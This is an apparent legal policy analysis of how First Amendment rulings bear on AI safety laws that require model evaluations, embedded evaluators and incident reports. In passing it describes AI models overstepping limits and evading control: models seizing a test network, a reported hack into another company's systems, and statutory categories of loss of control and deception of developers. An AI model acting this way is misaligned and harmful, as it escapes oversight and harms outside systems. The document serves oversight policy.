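Roberts's opening observation in FAIR that the Solomon Amendment, as a general matter, regulates conduct now carries little weight, since the same was true of Colorado's law. But he went on to examine the e-mails separately, which is close to what Gorsuch requires in Chiles. Roberts also wrote the opinion in *Humanitarian Law Project*, four years after FAIR, and joined Gorsuch's opinion in full, so he evidently saw no conflict among the three.

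The second question is about expressive conduct, such as burning a flag, so it fits the e-mails badly. An e-mail is ordinary speech, and the government wanted schools to send it to students because of its content. The question suits the schools' other claim, that turning recruiters away was a form of protest. The Solomon Amendment penalised unequal treatment regardless of what a school meant by it, much as a fire ban applies to burning flags and burning leaves alike.

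The first question, as worded, is why a law restricts speech, so it must be adapted for the Solomon Amendment, which restricted no e-mails. A version for compelled speech would be whether the law requires the words only because the conduct would be unlawful without them. Informed consent meets that test because operating on a patient without consent is an assault. The recruiters' e-mails also meet it, on Roberts's assumption that Congress could have ordered equal access directly. A school that told students about law firms' visits but not the Army's would violate such an order.

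The comparison is imperfect because a doctor's explanation is separate from the operation, while sending e-mails is part of the recruiting service itself. Suppose a school's careers office only forwarded employers' messages. *FAIR* seems to cover that school, because it would have to send the same e-mails for the Army as for other employers. But after *Chiles*, the school could argue that the law, as applied to it, regulates only speech.

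Governments will argue that *Chiles* does not reach compelled speech. Both of Gorsuch's questions are about what a law "restricts", his examples are all bans, and he called the issue narrow. He also knew how to distinguish FAIR, having done so three years earlier in *303 Creative*, but in *Chiles* he neither limited nor mentioned it. The Supreme Court has told lower courts to follow a precedent that directly controls a case until the Court itself overrules it. On this reading, *Chiles* leaves Roberts's analysis of the recruiters' e-mails unchanged.

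Companies can reply that *Riley*, the fundraisers' case, held that the difference between compelled speech and compelled silence has no constitutional significance when the speech is fully protected. *NIFLA*, from which Gorsuch took the exception for conduct, was also a case about a compelled notice. Even the dissent in *Chiles* called the doctors' challenge in *Casey* the "flipside" of Chiles's own, because they objected to speaking and she objected to silence. The law professor Nancy Marcus also treats compelled speech and compelled silence together in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Marcus on Healthcare Speech After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

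The wording favours the governments, but the informed-consent passage makes it hard to argue that *Chiles* has no bearing on compelled speech. Courts will most likely keep FAIR and insist more firmly on conduct separate from the speech. Most of the appeals court rulings that rely on FAIR would survive, including the one on age checks for supplements, and New York City's customer-data law would still fail.

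The Seattle ruling is more vulnerable because Judge Clifton declined to consider the two challenged provisions apart from the rest of the ordinance, while Gorsuch told courts to ask what a law does in the case at hand. Uber and Instacart now have a better argument than they had in early March. Seattle still has a good answer. The companies do more than talk, because they also close people's accounts, and the written policy determines when they may do so.

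It is also unclear what counts as "unlawful conduct". Gorsuch wrote of conduct that is separately unlawful, "like a traditional crime", and his informed-consent example involves assault. If only long-established crimes counted, a legislature could not create a new duty and then treat the accompanying words as incidental. But *Giboney* concerned a state statute on restraint of trade, and Roberts's example of the employer's sign involves a ban on discrimination that is only decades old. Both suggest that an ordinary regulatory statute is enough, provided it would prohibit something even without the speech requirement.

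### Kagan's reservation

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the whole majority opinion but wrote separately about laws that regulate speech on a subject regardless of viewpoint. She thought such a law would have raised "a different and more difficult question".

Justice Kagan found the case easy because Colorado's law discriminated by viewpoint. She wrote that the First Amendment would apply in the same way to the opposite law, a ban on therapy that affirms a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. A law that is content-based but viewpoint-neutral normally receives strict scrutiny too, but Kagan wrote that the Court has often relaxed this rule when there is no realistic possibility that officials are trying to suppress ideas. Her recent example was *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a viewpoint-neutral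 restriction on trademarks. She suggested that the Court might also relax the rule for many laws about what doctors and counsellors say, because medical care usually involves talking and laws regulating that care will tend to refer to the content of speech.

AI safety duties mostly belong in Kagan's category of laws that regulate speech by subject without favouring an opinion. A statute that requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights is one example. If a court held that such a duty falls outside FAIR, the state could still use Kagan's approach to argue for something less than strict scrutiny. That argument is uncertain because only two justices signed the concurrence and it discusses medicine. The majority repeated the general rule that content-based laws trigger strict scrutiny and did not take up her suggestion.

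### Jackson's dissent

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have upheld the lower courts' approach. In her view, "incidental" describes the state's objective. If a state regulates medical treatment, the burden on the speech of professionals who treat people by talking is a by-product. She accused the federal government, which had backed Chiles, of asking instead whether the speech is "integral" to a physical act. She thought the majority had adopted a similar but narrower theory. It made no sense to her that a state could regulate harmful treatment by scalpel but not by speech.

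She relied on the contrast between *Casey* and *NIFLA*. As she read them, Pennsylvania won because its disclosure requirement was part of regulating medical care, while California lost because its required notice was not tied to any treatment. She argued that it did not matter that abortion involves a physical procedure. In her view, Colorado's law was tied to a treatment, so it should be treated like Pennsylvania's.

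Jackson's test would help a government that relies on FAIR, because the government could defend a duty to speak by showing that it mainly aimed to regulate conduct, without identifying a separate act that the words accompany. Clifton's emphasis on the purpose of Seattle's ordinance is closer to Jackson's reasoning than to Gorsuch's. But Jackson dissented alone, and the majority raised the serious objection that almost any activity done with words, including teaching and protesting, can be described as conduct, and that a legislature can nearly always claim a practical aim.

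Jackson also doubted that Kagan's neutral category exists in medicine. She argued that a standard of care favors one viewpoint by design, because regulators adopt one view of what is safe and reject the others. Kagan answered in a footnote that several of the laws on Jackson's own list of endangered laws were viewpoint-neutral. The disagreement could matter for AI laws that go beyond reporting. A developer can describe its tests without agreeing with anyone about the results. But if a law requires it to adopt an official's judgement of which risks are unacceptable, it could use Jackson's point to argue that the law is viewpoint-based.

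She wrote that "no one knows what will happen now" and warned that rules against incompetent or cruel treatment might become unenforceable against professionals who do harm by speaking.

### How courts and companies have used *Chiles*

Businesses began citing the decision almost at once. Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin (2026), in *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*, found it cited in disputes over rent-setting software, artificial intelligence and employers' speech about unions. They expected the ruling to prompt more First Amendment litigation, but thought courts might confine *Chiles* to its facts. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted *Chiles* would reach beyond conversion therapy and weaken governments' defences of other laws on medical practice.

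The fullest argument over the two questions has come in New York. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and a 2025 state law bars software that collects and analyses rental prices to make such recommendations. Three days after *Chiles*, RealPage told the federal judge hearing its challenge that a recommendation is advice, and that *Chiles* protects advice. In reply, the state raised Gorsuch's first question. It argued that Chiles's clients wanted help with something lawful, but landlords who use shared software to coordinate rents are fixing prices.

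The state's argument is a natural use of *Giboney*, but the judge blocked the law in late September, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to show that the law regulates protected speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York asked the judge to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the company opposed the request. The state's difficulty may be that an algorithm can recommend a rent even when no landlord has agreed to fix prices, so the speech would be integral to unlawful conduct only in some cases.

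The AI company xAI made a bolder claim in April, when it sued over Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It said the law would force its staff to change editorial decisions about its model to promote the state's views on fairness. It also argued, much as Chiles had, that the law was viewpoint-based, because it exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado repealed the provisions in May, and Graves and colleagues considered the lawsuit's future uncertain.

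NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* goes further and treats *Chiles* as a warning against state AI bills that mandate disclosures. NetChoice, the trade association that sued in *Moody*, litigates against such laws. Its argument is strongest against a bill that would make a model repeat an official position and much weaker against a duty to report facts, because Gorsuch expressly preserved the exceptions for factual commercial disclosures and speech incident to conduct. NetChoice also says *Chiles* clarified existing doctrine without changing it, and FAIR is part of that doctrine.

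The Ninth Circuit has since rejected another state's claim to be regulating conduct. California had barred employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. Punishing a worker is conduct, but Judge Richard Tallman's opinion in *CA Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026) held on 29 October that the law singles out employers for their expression, because it applies only if the meeting conveys certain messages. The panel applied strict scrutiny and kept the law blocked. *Chiles* would support this result, though *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* (Bruenig, 2026) lists *NIFLA* and a similar Florida case among the significant authorities, but not *Chiles*.

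Judge Bennett, who dissented in the Seattle case, sat on that panel. The two rulings can be reconciled, though not easily. An employer in California could discipline someone for missing a meeting about safety but not for missing one about an election, so the topic of the speech decided whether the discipline was lawful. In Seattle, whether a company may lawfully close an account also depends partly on the wording of its written policy. But that policy sets out the company's grounds for closing accounts, whereas the opinions expressed in a California meeting did not set out the employer's grounds for discipline.

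Eleven days later, on 9 November, the same court ruled on compelled disclosures. One California law requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and a second requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court declined to block reporting of emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, so companies still had to meet the 10 November deadline for those figures. It held that the duties to report other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, and to publish climate-risk reports probably violate the First Amendment.

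## Mandated evaluations

Evaluations of AI models combine measurement with judgement. Climate reporting does too, since a company can read the electricity it buys off a meter but must judge how climate change may affect its business. A law can require an AI developer to run a test, admit outside testers, keep the results or state a conclusion about risk. FAIR is a much stronger defense for some of these requirements than for others.

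Massachusetts could become the first state to require independent AI evaluations. In July, the state Senate approved a provision under which outside evaluators would have to check the most advanced models for catastrophic dangers (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version of that bill has no AI provisions. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

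### What happens in a test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. The institute ran both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, against a hardened network that nobody was defending. Each model took over the network in every completed run. A setup error had given them some extra access at the start, but the institute had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

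Most of the work in such a test is physical or mechanical. Engineers build the network and connect a version of the model that lacks its usual safeguards. The model sends commands to the machines, and software records which machines the model controls. People then interpret the record. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

That rating depends on a definition with several vague words. OpenAI says a model can reach the Critical level by finding previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and building working attacks on them without human help. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level.

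Another evaluator, Irregular, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. The institute had used different targets, so both findings can be right. But a developer that had to combine them into a single statement of risk would need to decide how much weight to give each.

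### Running the test

Running a test is conduct in the ordinary sense, like crash-testing a car. Nobody watching a data centre run a simulated attack would see a message in it. If a law required only testing, a developer would have little basis for objecting under *FAIR*. It could still argue that the duty burdens expressive conduct, but that argument would face the *O'Brien* test, which is fairly easy for the government to satisfy.

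The case is stronger still when the test serves a rule about what the developer may do with the model. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would require models to meet government safety standards. The tests would show whether they did. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, so its tests would be less closely tied to any rule, although the government could still block a dangerous model. That tie matters more since *Chiles*, where Colorado lost partly because it regulated no conduct separate from the counsellor's words.

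*Chiles* also strengthens developers' position. Many evaluations consist of typing questions into a model and reading the answers, which a developer can call only an exchange of words. The developer can then argue that a legislature should not be able to turn that exchange into conduct by calling it a "test", since Colorado could not do so by calling a conversation "treatment". *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), a presentation to a Kentucky legislative committee, states flatly that AI outputs receive First Amendment protection, citing *Moody*. But *Moody* was about feeds of users' posts and did not decide whether AI outputs are protected.

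Even if outputs are speech, it is hard to show whose speech the test affects. Colorado controlled what Chiles could tell her clients, but a testing requirement leaves the developer free to say what it likes to its customers, and the model's test answers go only to the testers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, but gives the model no speech rights. In a test, the evaluator is the person using the model. The developer would have to explain how an answer that someone else elicited in private is the developer's own message.

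Prompts raise a smaller problem. The developer says nothing if outsiders write them. If the law requires the developer's own staff to write them, the staff must produce words, but those words are instructions that start a machine. *Giboney* is good authority that conduct does not become speech merely because someone carries it out partly in language.

### Who chooses the tests

A developer might object that choosing what to test is a scientific judgement that the state should not direct. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. But they are mainly concerned about a scheme in which the government would classify research and stop scientists from publishing it. A testing duty instead requires an additional experiment and forbids none. The developer can still run its own tests and publicly criticise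 the design of the official ones.

The objection still leaves a legislature with an awkward choice, because tests prescribed by an agency require no judgement from the developer but soon go out of date. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94 per cent of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra reached 100 per cent, so those tasks can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. Irregular's tests of evading detection still left plenty of room for higher scores, with the two models at 51 and 52 per cent.

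If the developer chooses the tests instead of an agency, the tests may keep up with the technology, but the developer must judge which dangers are worth testing for. The Seattle ruling suggests that this need not invalidate the mandate, since delivery companies also had to use judgement when they wrote their deactivation policies. The mandate would still be legally safer if an agency set the list of tests and revised it often, provided the agency can hire people who know which tests to include.

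The subject of a test also matters. An evaluator scores a hacking test by establishing whether the model got into the machine, which doesn't depend on the evaluator's politics, but a test for objectionable opinions can't be scored until somebody decides which opinions are objectionable. A law that required developers to run such a test, and marked a model down for certain views on immigration, would discriminate by viewpoint.

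Courts already look for signs of this. When xAI challenged California's law on training-data summaries, it argued that the state's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because the statement about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and nothing in the statute required disclosures about bias or suggested an effort to steer what models say. A state whose evaluation law required a bias score could not rely on that reasoning.

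Many safety tests fall between tests of hacking ability and tests of opinions. An evaluator who asks a model how to make a pathogen more infectious has to read and grade the answers, so the test depends on their subject matter. But the grade depends on whether the instructions would work, not on any viewpoint they express. A test for deception can compare what the model told the evaluator with what it did. Laws requiring these tests belong in Justice Kagan's category of laws that are content-based but viewpoint-neutral. Tests of political persuasion are more delicate. An evaluator can measure how far a model shifts people's opinions in any direction, but a statute that counted only shifts towards one party would not be neutral.

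### Admitting outside evaluators

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the parts of a mandated evaluation, this one most resembles the facts of FAIR, where the Court held that law schools are not speaking when they host military recruiters. By the same reasoning, a developer is not obviously speaking when it gives an evaluator workspace and system access.

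The developer's position is weaker than the schools' was in one respect. Recruiters came to campus to persuade students to join the Army, so the schools could at least say that they were helping to deliver a message, whereas evaluators come to observe. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the draft, described the purpose as bringing in "an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

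The SAFE AI Act would go further than the Solomon Amendment in one respect. A law school owed the military only the access it gave to other employers, whereas the Act would apply even to a developer that admitted nobody. Congress could follow FAIR almost exactly by requiring any developer that admits private evaluators to give government evaluators equal access. That would be poor policy, because a developer could avoid inspection by shutting everyone out, and it is probably unnecessary after the Seattle ruling.

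Some developers already give outside evaluators access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

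OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements raise no First Amendment problem, because the developers negotiated the terms. Under a statute, developers would negotiate fewer of the terms, and control over publication would depend on who does the testing. Reports published by government evaluators are the government's own speech, so a developer has no free speech right to edit them, though it could invoke trade-secret law to protect confidential details. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would instead rely on independent verification organisations, which are private and have their own speech rights. If a statute let a developer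 or an agency suppress their findings, these organisations might sue.

The choice of evaluator could also cause trouble. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some outside evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into reducing AI risk. A developer that regards the movement as hostile might object to letting people from it into its offices. The law schools objected to recruiters because of what the military stood for, and their objection failed. But the recruiters represented the government itself, and on Volokh's reading of the hosting cases, the government has less freedom to favour particular private speakers.

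A developer would cite *Pacific Gas* as precedent, because the commission in that case had favoured a group that opposed the utility. The comparison would be easy to make if a statute named one campaigning organisation as the official evaluator. Legislators could mostly avoid it by accrediting evaluators for technical skill and letting each developer choose from the list. Either way, the comparison is imperfect, because an evaluator who inspects a model and writes to an agency does not put anything in the developer's own publications.

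Embedded evaluators stay longer than the recruiters in *FAIR* did. They are still outsiders, unlike the scoutmaster in *Dale*, but they may hear a great deal. Kagan's footnote in *Moody*, on organisations that are expressive in some of their functions, suggests a sensible boundary between those functions and the rest. Access to test servers and records is easy to defend under *FAIR*. A right to sit in while staff draft the company's public comments on a bill would be much harder to defend, and it would add little to a test of whether a model can break into a network.

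FAIR resolves only the speech objection. When government officials enter a company's premises and examine its systems, they are also conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, with no chance to seek review before complying. An evaluation law would need to offer companies that chance, or the government would have to argue convincingly that frontier AI is one of the few industries so closely regulated that inspectors need no warrant.

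### A duty to write down risks to children

A law that requires a developer to say how dangerous its model is raises a harder problem. The most relevant decision is the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. The act required businesses to write a report on each online service that children were likely to use, describing the risks to children from the business's handling of data.

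The report had to cover eight matters where they applied, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, whether the algorithms could harm them, and whether the service used features that kept them online longer. The business also had to prepare a timed plan to reduce any risk it found before children could use the service, and give the report to the state's attorney general on request. Intentional violations carried penalties of up to $7,500 per child.

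California borrowed an argument from FAIR, saying the reports were incidental to protecting children from excessive collection and use of their data. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, held that the provision differed from the law in FAIR because its primary effect was to compel speech. He added that a state cannot shield a speech requirement from challenge by "bundling" it with provisions that regulate conduct.

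The state also pointed out that the reports would remain confidential. Smith replied that the First Amendment can apply to compelled speech even when only the government receives it, and cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision about charities having to disclose their donors to California. A developer could make the same argument about a risk report that an agency keeps confidential.

Smith objected that the reports made businesses give opinions and act as censors for the state by deciding what children should not see. At oral argument, California said a business could assess the risk of exposure without deciding what was harmful. Smith disagreed, using the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more material on the subject by the service. The business cannot say whether this creates a risk until it has decided which material about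 eating disorders is harmful.

The panel applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement would probably fail because the state could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught parents and children to use them, and enforced existing criminal laws. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that NetChoice was likely to win.

Opponents of AI regulation read *NetChoice v. Bonta* broadly. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that the decision will help to invalidate laws that require risk assessments, including laws on AI. Goldman, a law professor, had filed a brief in the case. The Kentucky presentation likewise lists risk assessments among the disclosures that the decision puts in doubt.

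In the opinion itself, Smith wrote on page 33 that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government "might not create a problem". He objected to this duty because the risk was children's exposure to disfavoured speech. He contrasted it with a California privacy regulation that requires companies handling the data of ten million or more consumers to disclose how many people asked them to delete, correct or see their information. In a footnote, he left open whether a requirement to report only on matters such as features that keep children online would survive.

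### Results and conclusions

A duty to keep test results is similar to the privacy regulation. A record that a model attacked a network 20 times and took control 14 times is a count, like the number of deletion requests. The record is also part of the test, as a notice about Room 123 is part of a recruiting interview, because a regulator can't use a test that left no record. A court might still subject the duty to some review, since compelled statements of fact are compelled speech, but the duty falls well within FAIR.

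Requiring a developer to write a conclusion about hacking risk still compels an opinion, but it largely avoids the censorship problem because the developer can assess that risk without deciding which ideas people should encounter. Smith treated the duty to "opine" as enough to trigger the First Amendment, and relied on controversy and censorship when he chose strict scrutiny. The requirement would therefore probably face some First Amendment review, though perhaps a kind less demanding than strict scrutiny.

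How much less is hard to say. Smith objected that the children's reports made businesses "go beyond opining about their products", which leaves room to treat a developer's opinion of its own model as commercial speech. But he also wrote that a company's opinions about its services are not commercial merely because it earns money from them. Courts can also call a risk controversial when the dispute is scientific rather than political. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe rulings that rejected cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as sharply about catastrophic risks from AI. The Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling against California's climate-risk reports also suggests that mandated evaluations are vulnerable, although companies had to publish the climate reports.

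The Seattle decision is a government's best available answer, but it is in tension with the 2024 ruling. Judge Clifton let Seattle rely on the rest of its ordinance, though Judge Smith had refused to let California do the same with its act. Judge Bennett joined Smith's opinion and repeated its objection in his Seattle dissent.

The easiest way to reconcile the two rulings is to ask whether the words control any conduct. A deactivation policy does, because it determines when a company may close a courier's account. A risk conclusion could too, if the law made a model's release depend on it. But if a developer may report that a model is "very dangerous" and still release it, the conclusion only informs the government, and the 2024 ruling is the closer precedent.

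A legislature can also avoid compelling developers to state the conclusion. Government evaluators can write their own, as the UK institute did, so no developer has to express an opinion. Or the law can require developers to disclose any rating they have already given their models. Although OpenAI's rating of a model as Critical would be an opinion, the disclosure that OpenAI gave that rating would be factual. The Ninth Circuit accepted something like this in its other 2024 decision, on social media companies' reports, when it suggested that a state could require disclosure of existing moderation policies. However, a developer could escape such a duty by never rating its models.

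### One clause in two drafts

Suppose a legislature is worried that models will break into company networks. It could write a clause that rests on conduct:

> A developer shall have a covered model attempt every exercise on the Agency's current list of network-attack exercises before offering the model to anyone outside the company. The developer shall let Agency evaluators repeat any exercise. The developer shall record the model version, the number of attempts and the number of networks compromised, and keep the record for five years.

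Or it could ask for an opinion:

> Before offering a covered model to anyone outside the company, a developer shall assess whether the model poses an unacceptable risk to society, including through harmful or misleading content. The developer shall send the Agency a report explaining its conclusion and its plan to reduce the risk.

The conduct draft mostly requires the developer to act, by running the exercises and opening its systems. The few details it must record are facts about the event, like the room and time in the recruiters' e-mails. The developer doesn't have to endorse anything and may say publicly that the exercises are a waste of money. Unlike the Solomon Amendment, the draft has no equal-treatment requirement. It also doesn't say what follows from a bad result, so a developer could argue that the exercises serve no rule about release. Even then, the record would still describe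 acts that the clause requires.

If a court removed the report from the opinion draft, the developer would only have to form an opinion and draw up a plan. "Unacceptable" requires a moral judgement, and "harmful or misleading content" recreates the eating-disorder problem almost word for word. Deleting the phrase about content would remove the censorship objection but leave the compelled opinion. To remove that too, the drafter would have to replace "unacceptable risk" with something countable, such as whether the model compromised more than half of the networks, which would bring the text close to the conduct draft.

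This fits the advice of Sokhansanj and Arnold, who urge legislators to ask for facts and to avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. The drawback of the conduct draft is that the agency would have to employ people who can interpret the figures for themselves. The developer usually knows its model better than anyone, and its interpretation may be more useful to a regulator than the score.

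A legislature that wants both clauses should at least make them easy to separate. California's children's act had no severability clause, a provision under which courts keep the valid parts of a law if they strike down others. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the rest of the act could stand.

### Evaluations as a condition of government contracts

Congress could also require evaluations only from developers that sell to the government. This is simple for the conduct draft under FAIR's rule on funding conditions. If the government may order a developer to run the exercises, it may also require them by contract.

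The condition could also cover models that the government isn't buying. The Solomon Amendment put a whole university's federal funding at risk if its law school denied equal access to military recruiters, and the Court accepted this because a direct order to the law school would have been valid. On that reasoning, an agency that buys one model could require tests of every model the developer offers.

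That rule does not settle the case of the opinion draft, because it covers only conditions that the government could validly impose by direct order. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) partly addresses what happens when a direct order would be invalid. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Roberts, again writing for the Court, struck the condition down. He held that the government may define what its money is for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

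An agency may ask a contractor for a written assessment of a model the agency is buying, much as it might ask an engineer for an opinion on a bridge. Its legal position would be weaker if it made the contractor adopt an official view of the dangers of AI in general.

The same distinction applies to tests of a model's opinions. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. An agency has a fair claim to decide how a model should answer in its own staff's government work, but no similar claim over the version the developer sells to everyone else. A contract that required the public version to pass the same test would look like the condition the Court struck down in 2013.

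Funding conditions can also arise without a statute. The White House accord on auditors is voluntary, and Stan reports that the companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If agencies began refusing contracts to developers that had not hired an auditor, the pledge would become a funding condition, and a court would have to ask whether Congress could have ordered the audit directly.

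## Incident reports to government

Speech compelled by an incident-reporting duty is harder to call incidental than speech compelled by an evaluation duty. An incident-reporting duty requires little except a document, while an evaluation duty also requires the developer to run the exercises or admit the people who will.

### What the three states require

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four parts: theft of model weights, loss of control, deception of the developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The other two states copied this list almost word for word.

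The states differ more on timing. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and its requirement of a definite incident, but legislators negotiated the stricter terms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also uses 72 hours and reasonable belief. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

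| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Open to public-records requests | No | No | No |
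| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

California developers file incident reports through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as confidential, but officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York's office may consider those risks but is not required to. The annual summaries combine incidents and leave out names, but there are so few frontier developers that a reader may be able to guess which one had an incident.

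Large developers must give the states a second confidential document, which summarizes any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It is normally due every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover an OpenAI hack that became public in 2026. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the act, regards the omission as a mistake. Under the statute, a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt or dies, so a model can break into another company's computers without triggering a report, unless it also deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk or causes harm on a catastrophic scale.

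### Comparing a report with the recruiters' e-mail

In some respects, an incident report is as modest a requirement as the e-mail about Room 123. The developer chooses its own wording on the topics the state lists. It doesn't have to praise the law or agree with the agency about AI, and it may criticise both in public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Reporting does not change the developer's own publications, so *Hurley* and *Moody* give the developer little help.

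The comparison with FAIR is less favourable to the state on when the duty arises. A law school had to send e-mails for the Army only if it sent them for other employers, whereas a developer must report an incident even if it has never reported anything to anyone. After the Seattle ruling, that difference probably doesn't defeat the state's argument.

The content of an incident report is also more demanding. The date of an incident is a simple fact, like the room number of an interview. But the developer also has to explain why the event meets a legal definition, which takes more than reporting the facts of the event.

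The most serious difference is that the law in FAIR required conduct besides speech, while the states' reporting sections require almost nothing besides the report. A law school would still have had to find the Army a room and include it in the interview schedule even if it had sent no e-mails. A developer has to investigate before it can write a report, but the reporting sections do not require an investigation or specify what the developer should do about the results.

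### What conduct does a report serve?

If a statute requires reports of events but does not regulate the events themselves, the compelled speech may not be incidental to any regulated conduct. SB 53 does not make it an offence to lose control of a model. A developer whose model escapes and kills someone complies fully with the reporting section by filing on time, although the developer may face a lawsuit under other laws.

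*Chiles* makes this a bigger problem for the states. Under Justice Gorsuch's reasoning, informed-consent laws survive because operating without consent is an assault. But a state can't say that a loss of control is lawful if reported and unlawful if not, because failing to report it violates only the duty to report.

A developer challenging the law could quote the legislative record to argue that California wanted information for its own sake, as New York City did when it ordered delivery platforms to hand over customer data. California's findings say that timely reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", which describes what officials will do rather than any duty of developers. A California State Assembly committee analysis says that the bill sets no particular standards for developers' published disclosures and only requires them to explain whether and how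 they manage catastrophic risks.

The state's best answer is that another part of the same act requires the developer to follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Failing to follow it carries the same maximum penalty as failing to report an incident.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will cut a model's network access within an hour of an alarm, but an incident report shows that the model kept its access for two days. The Attorney General then has grounds to investigate a breach that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. On this view, the report helps enforce a rule about conduct, much as Seattle's written policies helped enforce its rule about closing couriers' accounts.

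This is a respectable argument, but the connection is looser than in Seattle, where the policy itself controlled account closures. An incident report doesn't control anything, and the form has no question about whether the developer followed its framework. A model can cause an incident even when its developer has kept every promise, and may cause none when the developer has broken some.

The two duties also apply to different companies. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones have to follow a framework, so a smaller developer has no framework duty for its reports to help enforce. Smaller developers have little reason to sue, because the act's penalties apply only to large ones. But a large developer could cite the mismatch as evidence that the legislature did not design the reports to enforce frameworks.

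Illinois may have a timing problem too. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate sent to the house, the framework duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the reporting duty begins under the enacted law. On that timetable, developers would spend 2027 reporting incidents while the state had no frameworks to enforce. Judge Bennett relied on a similar gap in his Seattle dissent. Seattle could answer that couriers were already able to sue, but Illinois could not make that argument because its act gives private parties no right to sue.

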